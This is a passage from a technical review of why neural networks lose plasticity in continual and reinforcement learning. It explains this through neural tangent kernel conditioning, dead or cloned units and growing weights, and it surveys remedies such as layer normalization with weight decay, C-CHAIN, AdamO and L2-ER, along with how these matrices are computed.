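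These single examples show that quite different kinds of training can lead to similar kernels, but not how often each pattern occurs. In each case, Lyle and colleagues traced how the training may lead to such a kernel.

### A large constant in the targets

The reward game is harder than it appears because correct and wrong actions have nearly equal values. Suppose the agent values a reward one step later at 99 percent of an immediate one. If it always chooses correctly, its total future reward is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The correct action is therefore worth 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, and a wrong action followed by correct ones is worth 0.99 × 100 = 99. The two values share a constant of 99 and differ by only 1. The constant grows from about zero as the targets are updated during training.

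To test the effect of the constant alone, Lyle and colleagues trained convolutional networks on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images with nearly random targets plus an offset of 0, 8, 16 or 32. They then trained the networks on new random targets, with the same offset or none. In both cases, a larger original offset led to a higher final loss on the new targets. Training on larger targets with a mean of zero didn't have this effect. A network can therefore lose plasticity while its task stays the same, if the targets have a large mean.

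The activations in the last hidden layer gained a large component that was almost the same for every image. The networks mostly used this component to produce the offset, although they could have used the output layer's bias parameter. In networks without normalization layers, the largest singular value of these activations rose from the order of 10³ with no offset to 10⁸ with an offset of 100.

This shared component directly affects the kernel, because the last layer's weights contribute φᵢ · φⱼ to Kᵢⱼ, where φᵢ is the list of last-layer activations for input i. Suppose that

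φᵢ = 100u + vᵢ,

where u has length one and is the same for all inputs, and the vᵢ have length one and are at right angles to u and to each other. The contribution to K is then 10,001 on the diagonal and 10,000 everywhere else, which is a diagonal matrix plus a rank-one matrix. With 64 inputs, it has one eigenvalue of 640,001 and 63 eigenvalues of 1. If this were the whole kernel, a learning rate of 1/640,001 would correct an error shared by all the inputs in one step, but would take about 440,000 steps to halve any difference between their errors. Without the shared component, a learning rate of 1 would remove every error in one step.

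### Dead units and linear units

Shuffled labels damage the kernel in another way. Just after a shuffle, the network is confident in labels that are now mostly wrong, and gradient descent first reduces this confidence. Lyle and colleagues found that gradient descent did this largely by shrinking the hidden layer's activations. This lowered the input to many units on every image at once, which can leave a ReLU unit dead.

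Adam makes this more likely because it divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a slower running average of the squared gradient. Suppose the gradients have been close to zero and suddenly take a constant large value g. With the usual settings, the first average moves 10 percent of the way to its new value in one step, and the second only 0.1 percent. The first step is then

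0.1g / √(0.001g²) ≈ 3.2

times the learning rate, and the steps grow to about 6.6 times the learning rate before they shrink again. If both averages move by 10 percent, the steps never exceed the learning rate. In the 2023 experiments, Lyle and colleagues stopped such a collapse on shuffled MNIST labels by speeding up the second average and adding a larger constant to the denominator. In 2024 they found that resetting Adam's averages at the shuffle roughly halved the number of dead units, so outdated averages explain only part of the damage.

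Sudden changes did more harm than gradual ones. Lyle and colleagues shuffled between 1 and 100 percent of the CIFAR-10 labels at a time, and shuffled small fractions more often to keep the total change the same. The networks' performance hardly fell when only 1 percent of the labels changed at once, but fell quickly at 10 percent and above.

A dead unit contributes nothing to the kernel because its incoming and outgoing weights receive no gradient. Suppose only three units remain alive in the last hidden layer, and each is active on a different group of images. The last layer's contribution to K then consists of three blocks, each of rank one. Changing the last layer's weights can raise or lower the outputs for a whole group, but it can't raise the output for one image in a group while lowering it for another.

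Units can also become linear. A ReLU whose input is positive on every image passes that input on unchanged, and a smooth unit is almost linear if its input barely varies. Gradients still flow through such units, but if every unit in a network is linear, the output is a linear function of the input. For a network with one output and no biases, the gradient for the weights of layer l is Aₗxᵢ, where the matrix Aₗ is the same for every input. Adding up the layers gives

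Kᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀ(A₁ᵀA₁ + A₂ᵀA₂ + …)xⱼ,

so the rank of K can't exceed the number of input dimensions. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so for 5,000 images K has at most 784 non-zero eigenvalues. If the errors are random, on average at least 84 percent of their squared length lies in directions that small steps can't change. A sample of 64 images wouldn't reveal this limit, because K would have only 64 rows.

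Linear units don't always prevent learning, however. Lewandowski and colleagues trained a deep network with only linear units on 1,280 MNIST images with repeatedly shuffled labels. It learned every set of labels, while networks with ReLU and leaky ReLU units got worse. A linear function could fit each of these small tasks, so the limit on the rank didn't stop the linear network from learning them.

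### A kernel fitted to old errors

Successful learning can also leave a kernel badly suited to the next task. Rosseau and colleagues describe how gradient descent adapts the kernel to the current task, and argue that feature learning should do this. In the two-example case, changing the off-diagonal entry from 0.9 to −0.9 made the targets 1 and −1 fast to learn. But if the next task requires both outputs to rise by 1, each step at a learning rate of 0.5 removes only 5 percent of the remaining error. With the original kernel, the first step would have removed 95 percent.

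This is why Lyle and colleagues consider it important that the kernel doesn't collapse when targets change. But the example also shows a limit of their argument, because the change leaves the eigenvalues the same and so makes the kernel slower for some tasks and faster for others. For errors with random signs, the expected value of qᵀKq is the same for both kernels. If a network has become worse on random targets in general, its kernel must have become smaller or less well-conditioned, since a change in the fast direction alone wouldn't have this effect.

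Adaptation to earlier tasks can at first help a network learn new ones. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* measured the fraction of the loss on a new task that a network removed in 1, 10 and 100 steps. On MNIST with rearranged pixels and on a slowly changing regression task, this fraction rose quickly early in training, then gradually declined. The paper suggests that the networks learned something from the early tasks that was useful for later ones.

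### Fewer directions of curvature

Lewandowski and colleagues propose that in all these networks, the loss landscape at the start of a new task curves in fewer directions than it did for earlier tasks. They tested this with shuffled labels on MNIST and CIFAR-10, rearranged pixels on MNIST, and a series of 500 two-class tasks from ImageNet. In all four cases, the effective rank of kM, their substitute for the Hessian, tended to fall when networks lost plasticity.

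Other proposed explanations for plasticity loss were less consistent in the researchers' test with 1,280 MNIST images. The leaky ReLU network's updates grew as it lost plasticity, which contradicts the explanation that shrinking updates cause the loss. The rank of the activations fell in a tanh network that kept learning well, and the leaky ReLU network still lost plasticity when the researchers added a penalty to keep that rank high.

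Since kM and the gradient Gram matrix G have the same non-zero eigenvalues, the result also holds for G. To check whether it holds for the Hessian, Lewandowski and colleagues computed the exact Hessian of a small network. As fractions of the maximum possible rank, the effective ranks of the Hessian and M were close during the first few tasks. They matched less well later but still followed a similar trend.

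A lower effective rank doesn't necessarily mean that any direction has lost curvature, because one eigenvalue that grows large enough can bring the effective rank down to 1. The result is therefore compatible with the growing Hessian outliers in the random-walk comparison, and a large target offset could have the same effect. Both lost curvature and a very large eigenvalue are harmful for plain gradient descent, the latter because a steep direction forces a lower learning rate. But an optimizer that rescales each direction could still make progress in the unchanged directions, which it couldn't do if they had become completely flat.

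Lewandowski and colleagues also say they don't know what makes networks lose directions of curvature, so their account describes a common feature of networks that learn poorly without explaining how training produces it.

### Why gradient descent may not repair the damage

A low-rank kernel explains slow learning on the current task, but it doesn't explain why further training fails to restore the rank. In *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2026) therefore call earlier accounts based on kernel rank largely descriptive. They prove that gradient descent can't leave certain regions of parameter space by itself.

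One such region contains networks with frozen units, such as dead ReLUs, whose incoming weights get no gradient from any minibatch. Another contains networks with cloned units, which are units in the same layer with identical incoming weights and identical outgoing weights. Cloned units have the same activation on every input and receive the same derivative of the loss. Their weights get the same gradients, so the units are still identical after each gradient step.

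The argument about clones holds for any minibatch and any labels, so neither SGD noise nor a new task can separate them. Adam can't either if its running averages for the two units start out equal. Joudaki and colleagues prove a more general version in which individual weights may differ, as long as certain sums of weights are equal.

They confirmed the result by training a network, building a wider one from duplicates of its units, and continuing to train. The duplicates stayed identical with SGD, but either dropout or noise added to the gradients separated them. In fully connected networks, a single step with noise with a norm 1 percent of the gradient's was enough to start the separation.

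This sensitivity makes it less clear how far the theorem explains ordinary training, where units may be similar but are rarely exact copies. Whether similar units become more or less alike depends on the stability of these regions, which the theorem doesn't establish. A network of clones also behaves like a narrower network, which may still learn the next task well.

The result for frozen units assumes that they stay saturated. But when Lyle and colleagues shuffled a network's labels and tracked its units, some dead units became active again as the network learned the new labels, presumably because changes in earlier layers had shifted those units' inputs.

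Joudaki and colleagues also trained four types of network on 40 successive five-class tasks. Dead or duplicated units became more common as accuracy on the training data fell. They argue that loss of plasticity is a side effect of feature learning, because compressing features helps a network generalize on one task but also pushes it towards states with dead or duplicated units. If so, a network whose kernel stays close to its initial value should largely avoid this loss, though it would also learn fewer useful features.

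### Shrinking gradients in reinforcement learning

Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity*, attribute plasticity loss in reinforcement learning to a loss of kernel rank and a decline in gradient size. They note that a sufficiently large network with random parameters almost certainly has a full-rank kernel, but this guarantee no longer applies when each new round of reinforcement learning starts from the parameters left by the previous one. This argument doesn't show that rank is actually lost, and their main experiments track the gradients instead of the kernel.

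The decline in the gradient follows from how agents store experience. Many agents keep past episodes in a replay buffer and train on the average loss over the whole buffer. Suppose training has reached a minimum on the first k − 1 episodes, so that the gradient of their average loss is zero. When the agent adds episode k, the gradient at the start of the next round is

(1/k) × (gradient on the new episode) + (a term for the change in the targets).

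With 1,000 episodes in the buffer, the new episode contributes a thousandth of its own gradient. Wu and colleagues conclude that the initial gradient shrinks in proportion to 1/k, but this requires the term for the targets to vanish. It does at the last step of an episode, where the target is the reward. At earlier steps, the targets depend on the network's changing predictions, so the whole gradient doesn't have to shrink at this rate.

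This kind of slowdown can happen even if K is perfectly conditioned. The new episode would also get only a thousandth of the total weight if a fresh network were trained on the same buffer. The slowdown would then come from averaging old and new data, and a probe task with equally weighted examples might show no loss of plasticity.

In an experiment with a simulated running humanoid, Wu and colleagues gave older experience more weight than usual. The gradients became smaller, more units received very little gradient, and the agent performed worse. This fits the theory, but older experience is also less relevant to how the agent currently behaves, which could itself harm performance.

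### Symptom or cause?

The Atari experiments by Lyle and colleagues show how hard it is to interpret the matrices without changing them. The researchers trained agents on 57 games, with three random seeds per game, and plotted the gradient covariance matrix C as heat maps at different points in training. The heat maps varied greatly between games, networks and even seeds. In several games, the gradients were highly collinear at first and became more independent later. Agents whose gradients stayed collinear for longer generally took longer to start improving.

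The clearest case was Freeway, a game in which agents either do very well or learn nothing. Every agent that improved had a matrix with more weight on the diagonal, while every agent that failed kept its initial collinear gradients. The collinear gradients may have prevented learning, or the failure to learn may have kept the gradients collinear, since an agent that never scores sees little variation in its targets. Lyle and colleagues leave open which came first. The agents that failed at Freeway also never started learning, so they are not an example of lost plasticity. Across the games, Lyle and colleagues found no obvious relation between the Hessian's eigenvalues and performance.

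The inputs can change the kernel too. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) tracked the effective rank of K in agents that moved between rooms of different sizes in a grid world. The rank changed with room size for every training method, because an agent moving at random saw fewer distinct views in the larger room. In a simulated running task, the rank depended mostly on the current task, because large offsets in the observations saturated the tanh units. A drop in rank after a change of task may therefore come from the new inputs rather than from damage done by earlier training. Computing the kernel of a newly initialized network on the same inputs would help separate the two effects.

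The same paper describes agents trained with a genetic algorithm, which changes parameters at random and keeps the changes that work. The agents' weights grew so large that the gradient for improving their behaviour vanished, so gradient descent could no longer train them. Random changes still altered their behaviour, and the agents kept adapting after every change of task.

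## Does changing the kernel restore the ability to learn?

Networks that learn new tasks badly often have collinear gradients and an ill-conditioned kernel, but a network that fails for some other reason could have both too. If the kernel is the cause, repairing it should restore learning. No one can adjust the kernel alone, because it depends on every parameter. Researchers instead change the network's design, loss or optimizer, and each of these changes affects more than the kernel.

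Replacing the network with a newly initialized one gives it a new kernel and usually restores learning, but it also removes dead units, large weights, confident wrong predictions and Adam's outdated averages. The recovery therefore doesn't show which of these changes was responsible.

### Layer normalization

Layer normalization takes the inputs to all the units in a layer on one example, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. In its simplest form, it prevents these inputs from all being negative, so some ReLU units stay active on every example. Layer normalization can also revive dead units. Rosseau and colleagues explain that it combines the inputs of all the units, so a dead unit's weights can still receive a gradient through the active ones.

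In their 2023 paper, Lyle and colleagues compared several remedies on agents playing the image-labelling game and used the probe task to measure plasticity. Layer normalization helped, as did resetting the last layer whenever the targets were updated. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, did not help, nor did resetting only the optimizer. In a convolutional network, layer normalization also prevented the rise in sharpness that occurred without it.

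They then added layer normalization after every hidden layer of a double DQN agent, a standard agent for Atari games, and changed nothing else. They trained it on 57 games with three random seeds per game, and scores improved across the benchmark. Many of the largest gains came in games where the original agent had highly collinear gradients or an ill-conditioned Hessian. The gradients also tended to be less collinear where scores rose, but the reduction over all the games was slight.

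The agents differed only in normalization, so normalization must have caused the higher scores. But as in Freeway, the change in the gradient covariance matrix C may be a result of learning rather than its cause. Lyle and colleagues say their evidence doesn't definitively show that the gains came from better plasticity. A stronger test would compare the two agents' cosine-scaled kernels before their scores diverge, because these kernels don't depend on the current errors.

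### Why weight decay helps normalized networks

Weight decay did little in the 2023 tests, but in their 2024 paper Lyle and colleagues found that combining it with layer normalization was highly effective. They trained three types of network on 20 successive tasks made from CIFAR-10, each lasting 75,000 steps. The tasks changed the images, changed the labels or added new classes. With both remedies, accuracy tended to rise from task to task. The combination also lowered the loss on later tasks when networks learned from wildlife photographs taken at one location after another.

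Layer normalization creates a problem that weight decay can solve. Multiplying all the weights into a normalized layer by a positive number α doesn't change the layer's output, because normalization divides α out again. For these weights W,

f(αW) = f(W), so (gradient at αW) = (gradient at W) / α.

If the weights grow tenfold, their contribution to the neural tangent kernel K becomes 100 times smaller. If the weights in every layer grew this much, the condition number of K would stay the same, but plain gradient descent with a fixed learning rate would need about 100 times as many steps. Adam would need about ten times as many, because its steps don't shrink with the gradient. Lyle and colleagues found that normalized networks got steadily worse at new tasks as their weights grew.

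The condition number, effective rank and C don't detect this kind of slowdown because they don't depend on the kernel's overall size. A higher learning rate can compensate for a smaller kernel, but experiments on a series of tasks usually keep the learning rate fixed.

Lyle and colleagues also tested three methods aimed at the conditioning of the loss landscape: Shampoo, an optimizer that takes curvature into account; a penalty on the squared length of the gradient; and a method that keeps some of the network's features close to their initial values. They tested all three in networks with layer normalization. The methods sometimes improved the final results, but none consistently did better than layer normalization with weight decay.

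This is evidence against the idea that poor conditioning is the whole problem. The Gauss-Newton method illustrates that uneven eigenvalues don't slow an ideal curvature-aware step. If they were the only obstacle, other methods should have struggled to outperform a good approximation to that step.

The comparison isn't decisive, though. Shampoo only approximates the ideal step, and no optimizer can make progress in a direction whose eigenvalue is exactly zero. The runs with these methods also used no weight decay, so growing weights could still have slowed learning. Adding weight decay to the Shampoo runs would better separate the two problems.

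Weight decay interfered with training in reinforcement learning, so Lyle and colleagues used layer normalization alone for their Atari agents. This gave modest but consistent gains.

### Changing how the network represents its targets

Layer normalization only partly prevents the damage from targets with a large mean. Such targets lead the network to produce activations like 100u + vᵢ, where u is the same for every input and vᵢ varies. Layer normalization divides these activations by their length, which makes them smaller but leaves the angles between them unchanged. The last layer's contribution to K is therefore as ill-conditioned as before, unless subtracting each activation vector's mean happens to remove u.

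Lyle and colleagues avoided the large activations by turning the prediction into a classification problem. They placed a grid of points over the possible values and represented each target as probabilities on the two nearest points. With points at 90 and 100, a target of 99 becomes a probability of 0.1 on 90 and 0.9 on 100. The network can then represent a large value without a large output.

In the reward game, this remedy appeared to eliminate the loss of plasticity when the agent discounted future rewards by 1 percent per step, but it failed when the agent ignored future rewards. Lyle and colleagues attribute the failure to a different cause of plasticity loss, softmax probabilities so close to 0 or 1 that the loss jumped on a new task. Mixing the target probabilities with a uniform distribution reduced this problem.

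### Reducing churn

The off-diagonal entries of K can be the direct target of a remedy. Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn*, study the change in a network's output on examples outside the current minibatch, which they call churn. For an example i outside a minibatch of B examples,

churn on i ≈ −(η/B) × (sum of Kᵢⱼqⱼ over the examples j in the minibatch).

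In the two-example kernel with 0.9 off the diagonal, suppose the first example's output is too high by 1. A step on this example alone, with a learning rate of 0.5, lowers its output by 0.5 and the second example's output by 0.45. The change in the second output is churn, which helps if that output was also too high and hurts if it was too low.

Tang and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which training on simple targets makes the output gradients of different examples more alike, which lowers the rank of K and increases churn. The next task starts with a kernel shaped by that earlier churn, and its gradients become even more alike.

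Their remedy, C-CHAIN, draws a second batch of examples at each step and adds a penalty equal to half the average squared churn on them. For one training example j and one outside example i, the penalty is approximately

½η²Kᵢⱼ²qⱼ².

It can fall because Kᵢⱼ moves towards zero, which makes the output gradients less correlated, or because the error qⱼ shrinks. With the squared loss, the part of the gradient that acts through qⱼ is η²Kᵢⱼ² times the ordinary loss gradient of example j, so it lengthens the training step. With a full minibatch, the contributions of different examples can also oppose the ordinary step. Tang and colleagues describe the effect as an adjustment that may speed up or slow down learning.

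The tests of C-CHAIN covered 24 environments, each a sequence of tasks. Sixteen were procedurally generated games from the ProcGen collection, in which the agent played five levels in turn. Four were simple control problems in which the noise added to the agent's observations changed from task to task. The other four involved simulated walking robots and small arcade games. In all 24 environments, the agent scored higher on average with C-CHAIN than without it, and C-CHAIN was the best of the remedies tested in 14 of the 16 ProcGen games.

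| Environment | Ordinary training | Fresh network for each task | C-CHAIN | Best other remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 62 | 300 | 160 | 266 |
| LunarLander | −499 | 1 | −17 | −7 |
| MountainCar | −347 | −323 | −246 | −268 |
| Starpilot (ProcGen) | 8.0 | 13.1 | 19.7 | 18.1 |
| Heist (ProcGen) | 2.4 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| Leaper (ProcGen) | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Total over 16 ProcGen games | 55 | 71 | 102 | 77 |

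Tang and colleagues computed the kernel throughout training in Starpilot. With ordinary training, its rank fluctuated and fell while its off-diagonal entries grew sharply. C-CHAIN kept the rank high and the off-diagonal entries small. Tang and colleagues also split the gradient of C-CHAIN's penalty into a component along the ordinary gradient and a component perpendicular to it. Each component helped by itself in the two games they tested, but the perpendicular one helped more. They use the perpendicular component as a stand-in for the effect on the kernel, so this is fairly direct evidence that reducing the off-diagonal entries contributes to the gains.

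It is less clear that C-CHAIN restores a lost ability. In Heist, a fresh network for each level scored no better than a network that kept training, so training on earlier levels had apparently not reduced the network's ability to learn. C-CHAIN still raised the score by about 64 percent. Tang and colleagues suggest that even a fresh agent loses plasticity within a single task, because its changing behaviour changes its training data. The gain could also mean that C-CHAIN is a better way to train these agents.

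C-CHAIN also has weaknesses. It learned slowly at first in MountainCar, perhaps because less churn means that useful exploratory behaviour spreads more slowly to new situations. In games with rare rewards, some runs still scored close to zero. On MNIST images with random labels or rearranged pixels, C-CHAIN improved on ordinary training but did less well than two simpler methods, one that pulls the weights towards their initial values and one that limits their size.

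The random-label result matters because learning random labels is a particularly direct test of plasticity. Tang and colleagues suggest that churn builds up more in reinforcement learning, where a network's own outputs influence its later training. If so, correlated output gradients may be a major cause of failure in reinforcement learning but a smaller one in other settings.

### The best kernel for an unknown task

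If nothing is known about the next task, a network's errors could lie in any direction. Rosseau and colleagues conclude that the network's kernel should then have a condition number of 1, which makes it a multiple of the identity matrix, so that every error shrinks at the same speed.

No finite network can have a kernel equal to the identity for every set of inputs. The output gradients of all the examples would have to be at right angles to one another, and a network with a million parameters can have at most a million such gradients. Rosseau and colleagues therefore look for a kernel that is close to the identity on average when the inputs are random. Random inputs with many dimensions are already almost at right angles to one another.

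The network then has to preserve this arrangement from layer to layer. It does so if each layer's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the layer's outputs with respect to its inputs, has singular values close to 1. This condition is called dynamical isometry. In a linear network with one output, L layers and orthogonal weight matrices, each layer contributes xᵢ · xⱼ to the kernel, so

Kᵢⱼ = L(xᵢ · xⱼ).

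Every layer has to meet the condition. If one layer stretches a direction tenfold and the next shrinks it tenfold, the two together preserve lengths, but the stretching distorts the activations between them and their contribution to K.

The kernel is still only as well conditioned as the inputs, as in Combette and colleagues' very deep networks, and real images are not random points.

Nonlinear units make the condition harder to meet, because a ReLU discards any direction in which its input is negative. Rosseau and colleagues therefore also tested MaxMin units, which sort their inputs in pairs. Sorting only reorders the numbers, so gradients keep their lengths as they pass back through the layer. The angles between different examples' gradients can still change, which allows the network to learn features.

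For ordinary units, they control only the weights. For a weight matrix W with at least as many rows as columns, their penalty is the sum of the squared entries of WᵀW − I, which equals

(σ₁² − 1)² + (σ₂² − 1)² + …,

where σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the singular values of W. Older remedies control less than this. Some rescale each weight matrix to its original overall size, which fixes only the average squared singular value. Squared singular values of 1.99 and 0.01 have an average of 1, but the layer stretches one direction 14 times as much as the other. Spectral regularization limits only the largest singular value, and weight decay pulls all of them towards zero instead of one.

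Their optimizer, AdamO, applies this penalty in a step separate from Adam's update. Adam's running averages then contain only gradients from the task, so the penalty doesn't distort the step sizes for learning. The separate step adds a few percent to the computation time.

The penalty can also move the weights of dead units, which receive no gradient from the task. It pushes the weight vectors of different units towards right angles with each other, so a change in an active unit's weights may also shift a dead unit's weights and reactivate it. This isn't guaranteed, but Rosseau and colleagues found far fewer inactive units with their methods.

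They tested the methods on up to 1,000 successive tasks with rearranged pixels, random labels or shuffled classes. The methods did better than the alternatives in all three settings, though by a smaller margin with shuffled classes. On four small arcade games repeated for 20 cycles, an ordinary agent gradually lost its ability to learn, while agents trained with AdamO kept performing well.

The kernels also stayed better conditioned, as the theory predicts, but so did the weight matrices and the layer Jacobians, and more units stayed active. The experiments therefore support these connected changes as a group, but don't show that the kernel's condition number was the one that mattered. Reviving the dead units while leaving the weight matrices ill-conditioned would help to separate the effects of these changes.

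### How many directions are fast enough?

A network doesn't need equal eigenvalues if it has enough time to learn along the slower directions. Prakash and colleagues make this precise for a linearized network with the squared loss. They call a direction fast if T training steps reduce the error along it to at most a fraction γ of its starting value. Since each step multiplies this error by 1 − ηλ, a fast direction needs an eigenvalue of at least

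(1 − γ^(1/T)) / η ≈ −ln(γ) / (ηT).

With 1,000 steps, a learning rate of 0.01 and γ = 0.01, the threshold is about 0.46. The number of eigenvalues above the threshold is the kernel's ε-rank. Unlike the condition number, it depends on the kernel's overall size and the training time.

In every slow direction, more than a fraction γ of the initial error remains after training. For the final error to have length at most r, the slow part of the initial error, meaning the part in the slow directions, must therefore have length at most r/γ. This condition is necessary but loose, since with γ = 0.01 it rules out success only if the slow part starts more than 100 times as large as the allowed final error. A low ε-rank is also harmless if the errors lie in the few fast directions.

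Prakash and colleagues use MNIST images with rearranged pixels to rule out differences in task difficulty as the reason a network gets worse. Applying the same rearrangement to every image leaves the dot products between images unchanged. In the infinitely wide version of their model, the kernel is therefore the same for every task, and a newly initialized network should learn them all equally easily. If a network gets worse over a series of such tasks, its earlier training must be the cause.

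They trained a linearized ReLU network of width 1,000 on these tasks with the cross-entropy loss. Accuracy fell together with the ε-rank of the loss-weighted kernel, W^½KW^½, where W contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. Training can't change the unweighted kernel K in this model, because it updates only one layer of weights and the pattern of active units is fixed. The fall in rank must therefore come from W, which shrinks as predictions become more confident. So a network can lose plasticity even when training has not damaged K. In the same experiment, starting with low-rank features made the loss of plasticity worse, which is some evidence that rank itself affects plasticity.

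To prevent the collapse in ordinary networks, Prakash and colleagues combine weight decay with a reward for high effective rank in each layer's activations. The reward relies on an approximation that builds a layer's curvature matrix from one matrix for its activations and another for the gradients passing back through it. Under this approximation, the curvature matrix's rank is the product of the other two ranks, so the loss curves in more directions when the activations vary in more directions.

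They tested the combination, called L2-ER, and its two parts on four series of tasks. One used MNIST images with rearranged pixels, and another used new pairs of ImageNet classes. A third added CIFAR-100 classes five at a time, and the last used a simulated walking robot on a floor with changing friction.

| Method | Rearranged MNIST | ImageNet pairs | Growing CIFAR-100 | Walking robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
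| Ordinary training | Lost plasticity | Lost plasticity | Lost plasticity | Lost plasticity |
| Rank reward alone | Lost plasticity | Lost plasticity | Lost plasticity | Lost plasticity |
| Weight decay alone | Kept plasticity | Lost plasticity | Kept plasticity | Kept plasticity |
| Both (L2-ER) | Kept plasticity | Kept plasticity | Kept plasticity | Kept plasticity |
| Layer normalization and weight decay | Lost plasticity | Kept plasticity | Kept plasticity | Kept plasticity |
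| Spectral regularization | Kept plasticity | Kept plasticity | Lost plasticity | Kept plasticity |

The rank reward failed in all four cases when used alone, as a similar penalty did in Lewandowski and colleagues' experiments. Weight decay alone was enough in three of the cases. In the fourth, the ImageNet pairs, it worked only when combined with the rank reward. High-rank activations therefore seem to help in some cases, but only if something else limits the size of the weights.

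Prakash and colleagues suggest that weight decay works by adding a positive constant to every eigenvalue. But that constant is the curvature of the penalty itself, and it doesn't make the network's outputs easier to change. Weight decay more plausibly helps by keeping the weights small, which also limits overconfident predictions.

The timing of the collapse is stronger evidence that it causes the failure to learn. Prakash and colleagues measured the Hessian at the start of each new task and found that it had lost most of its directions of curvature before the network failed, so the failure on that task can't have caused the collapse. But large weights or dead units left over from earlier tasks could have caused both, and the researchers describe their causal claim as empirical.

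### The cost of an even kernel

Several of these remedies push the kernel towards the identity matrix, while feature learning makes it uneven. With an identity kernel, nothing learned from one example carries over to another, so the network does poorly on examples outside the training set. Xiao and colleagues' chaotic networks failed on new images for this reason.

Churn and generalization both occur because training on one example changes the network's output on others. A network with no churn could not improve its answer on one photograph of a cat by training on another. C-CHAIN's slow start in MountainCar may be a mild case of this problem.

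Rosseau and colleagues reply that the kernel should be even only before training on a new task begins. It should then adapt during training, so their penalty has to be weak enough to allow this. In their experiments with random labels, a fairly broad range of penalty strengths worked well. Weaker penalties failed to preserve the kernel's conditioning, and stronger ones interfered with learning.

Random labels contain no pattern to generalize, so tests with them can't show whether the penalty harms generalization. Rosseau and colleagues did measure accuracy on new images in the tests with rearranged pixels and shuffled classes, and AdamO did well there too. At this strength, the penalty evidently left enough room for useful features. The accuracy of Lyle and colleagues' networks rose over 20 tasks, which also shows that a network can benefit from earlier tasks without losing its ability to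 learn.

Keeping the weights close to their initial values worked better than C-CHAIN on MNIST but worse in 15 of the 16 ProcGen games. Tang and colleagues suggest that good solutions for MNIST lie near the initial weights, while harder games may require the weights to move much further.

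## How well do the measurements predict whether a network will learn?

A measurement can be useful without identifying the cause of a failure. If it predicts which networks will learn a new task slowly, researchers can reset or replace those networks in time. To test its predictions, they have to compute the matrices on real networks, which usually takes so much computation that they have to use shortcuts that can change the result.

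### The cost of one gradient per example

The gradient Gram matrix G and the neural tangent kernel K require a separate gradient for each example, which ordinary training doesn't store because the software adds the gradients up as it computes them. For a network with a billion parameters, 512 gradients at four bytes per number take up about 2 terabytes. For a classifier, K also requires a separate gradient for each class. Novak, Sohl-Dickstein and Schoenholz (2022), in *Fast Finite Width Neural Tangent Kernel*, note that even modest networks have tens of millions of parameters. With ten million parameters and the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the output gradients for a single image contain ten billion numbers.

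The simplest shortcut is to use a small sample, often 64 to 512 examples in studies of plasticity. A program can also save memory by processing the network one layer at a time. Because a dot product is a sum over the parameters, the program can add one layer's contribution to the matrix and discard that layer's gradients before moving to the next.

Another shortcut is random projection, which multiplies every gradient by the same random matrix to get a much shorter vector. With 10,000 entries per shortened vector, the cosine between two perpendicular gradients is typically within about 0.01 of zero after projection. That is accurate enough for a heat map, but the projection can distort the eigenvalues. For 512 mutually perpendicular gradients of length one, all the eigenvalues of G are 1. After the projection they range from about 0.6 to 1.5, so the condition number rises from 1 to about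 2.5.

For a classifier, researchers often replace the outputs with their sum, so each image has one gradient instead of one per class. With 1,000 classes, the kernel then has a million times fewer entries. *A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation to the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* (Mohamadi, Bae and Sutherland, 2022) proved that this smaller kernel, suitably scaled, converges to the true kernel at initialization as networks become wider.

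The proof doesn't cover trained networks, where this shortcut can fail. If the two outputs of a classifier always change by equal and opposite amounts, their sum never changes, so the shortcut gives a kernel of zero even though the network can learn. The cross-entropy loss makes such a failure plausible because its derivatives with respect to the outputs add up to zero on every example, so training pushes some outputs up and others down by the same total amount.

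Novak and colleagues developed two faster ways to compute the exact kernel. One multiplies K by a vector v without storing J. A backward pass gives Jᵀv, and a forward pass of derivatives then gives J(Jᵀv). Repeating this for each output builds the kernel column by column. In a fully connected network, the method reduces the computation by a factor equal to the number of outputs. It helps less in convolutional networks, where each pass takes a lot of computation because the network uses the same weights at many positions in the image.

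The other method uses the structure of each layer. As in the analysis of shattered gradients, a fully connected layer contributes (aᵢ · aⱼ)(δᵢ · δⱼ) to Kᵢⱼ. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units, this product takes about 2,000 multiplications, compared with a million for the dot product of the full gradients. Novak and colleagues found that this method was almost always the faster of the two and could handle fully connected networks up to 64 times as large as the other methods. They used it to compute the full 1,000-by-1,000 block for pairs of ImageNet images. But the kernel for 512 such images would have 512,000 rows and take up about a terabyte.

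### Choices that change the answer

For a network with one output, a kernel computed from 64 examples has 64 rows, so its rank can't exceed 64, and it can't show whether the network could fit 10,000 examples. The condition number also depends on the sample. If all output gradients have length one and every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.9, the condition number is 577 for 64 examples and 4,609 for 512. Researchers should therefore compare the ranks or condition numbers of two networks only when they are computed from the same number of examples, and preferably the same examples.

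Formulas for the effective rank can disagree completely. Suppose a matrix has one eigenvalue of 100 and 99 eigenvalues of 1.

| Formula | Effective rank |
|---|---|
| Number of eigenvalues that make up 99 percent of their sum | 99 |
| Number of eigenvalues that make up 99 percent of the sum of their squares | 1 |
| Exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues' shares of their sum | About 20 |

*Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* uses the sum of squares for the kernel and both the sum of squares and the entropy for activations. The result also depends on whether a formula is applied to J or to K, because the eigenvalues of K are the squares of the singular values of J.

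Batch normalization makes it unclear what a per-example gradient is. Suppose a minibatch has two examples, and a unit's input is 1 on the first and 3 on the second. After normalization, the values are −1 and 1. If the second example's input is −1 instead, the first example's value becomes 1. So the first example's output and gradient depend on which other examples are in the minibatch. Passing each example through a fully connected network by itself doesn't work, because subtracting the mean turns every input to the unit into zero. Researchers can fix the means and variances at stored values, but the resulting gradients ignore part of the effect of a real training step. Layer normalization avoids this problem because it normalizes each example separately.

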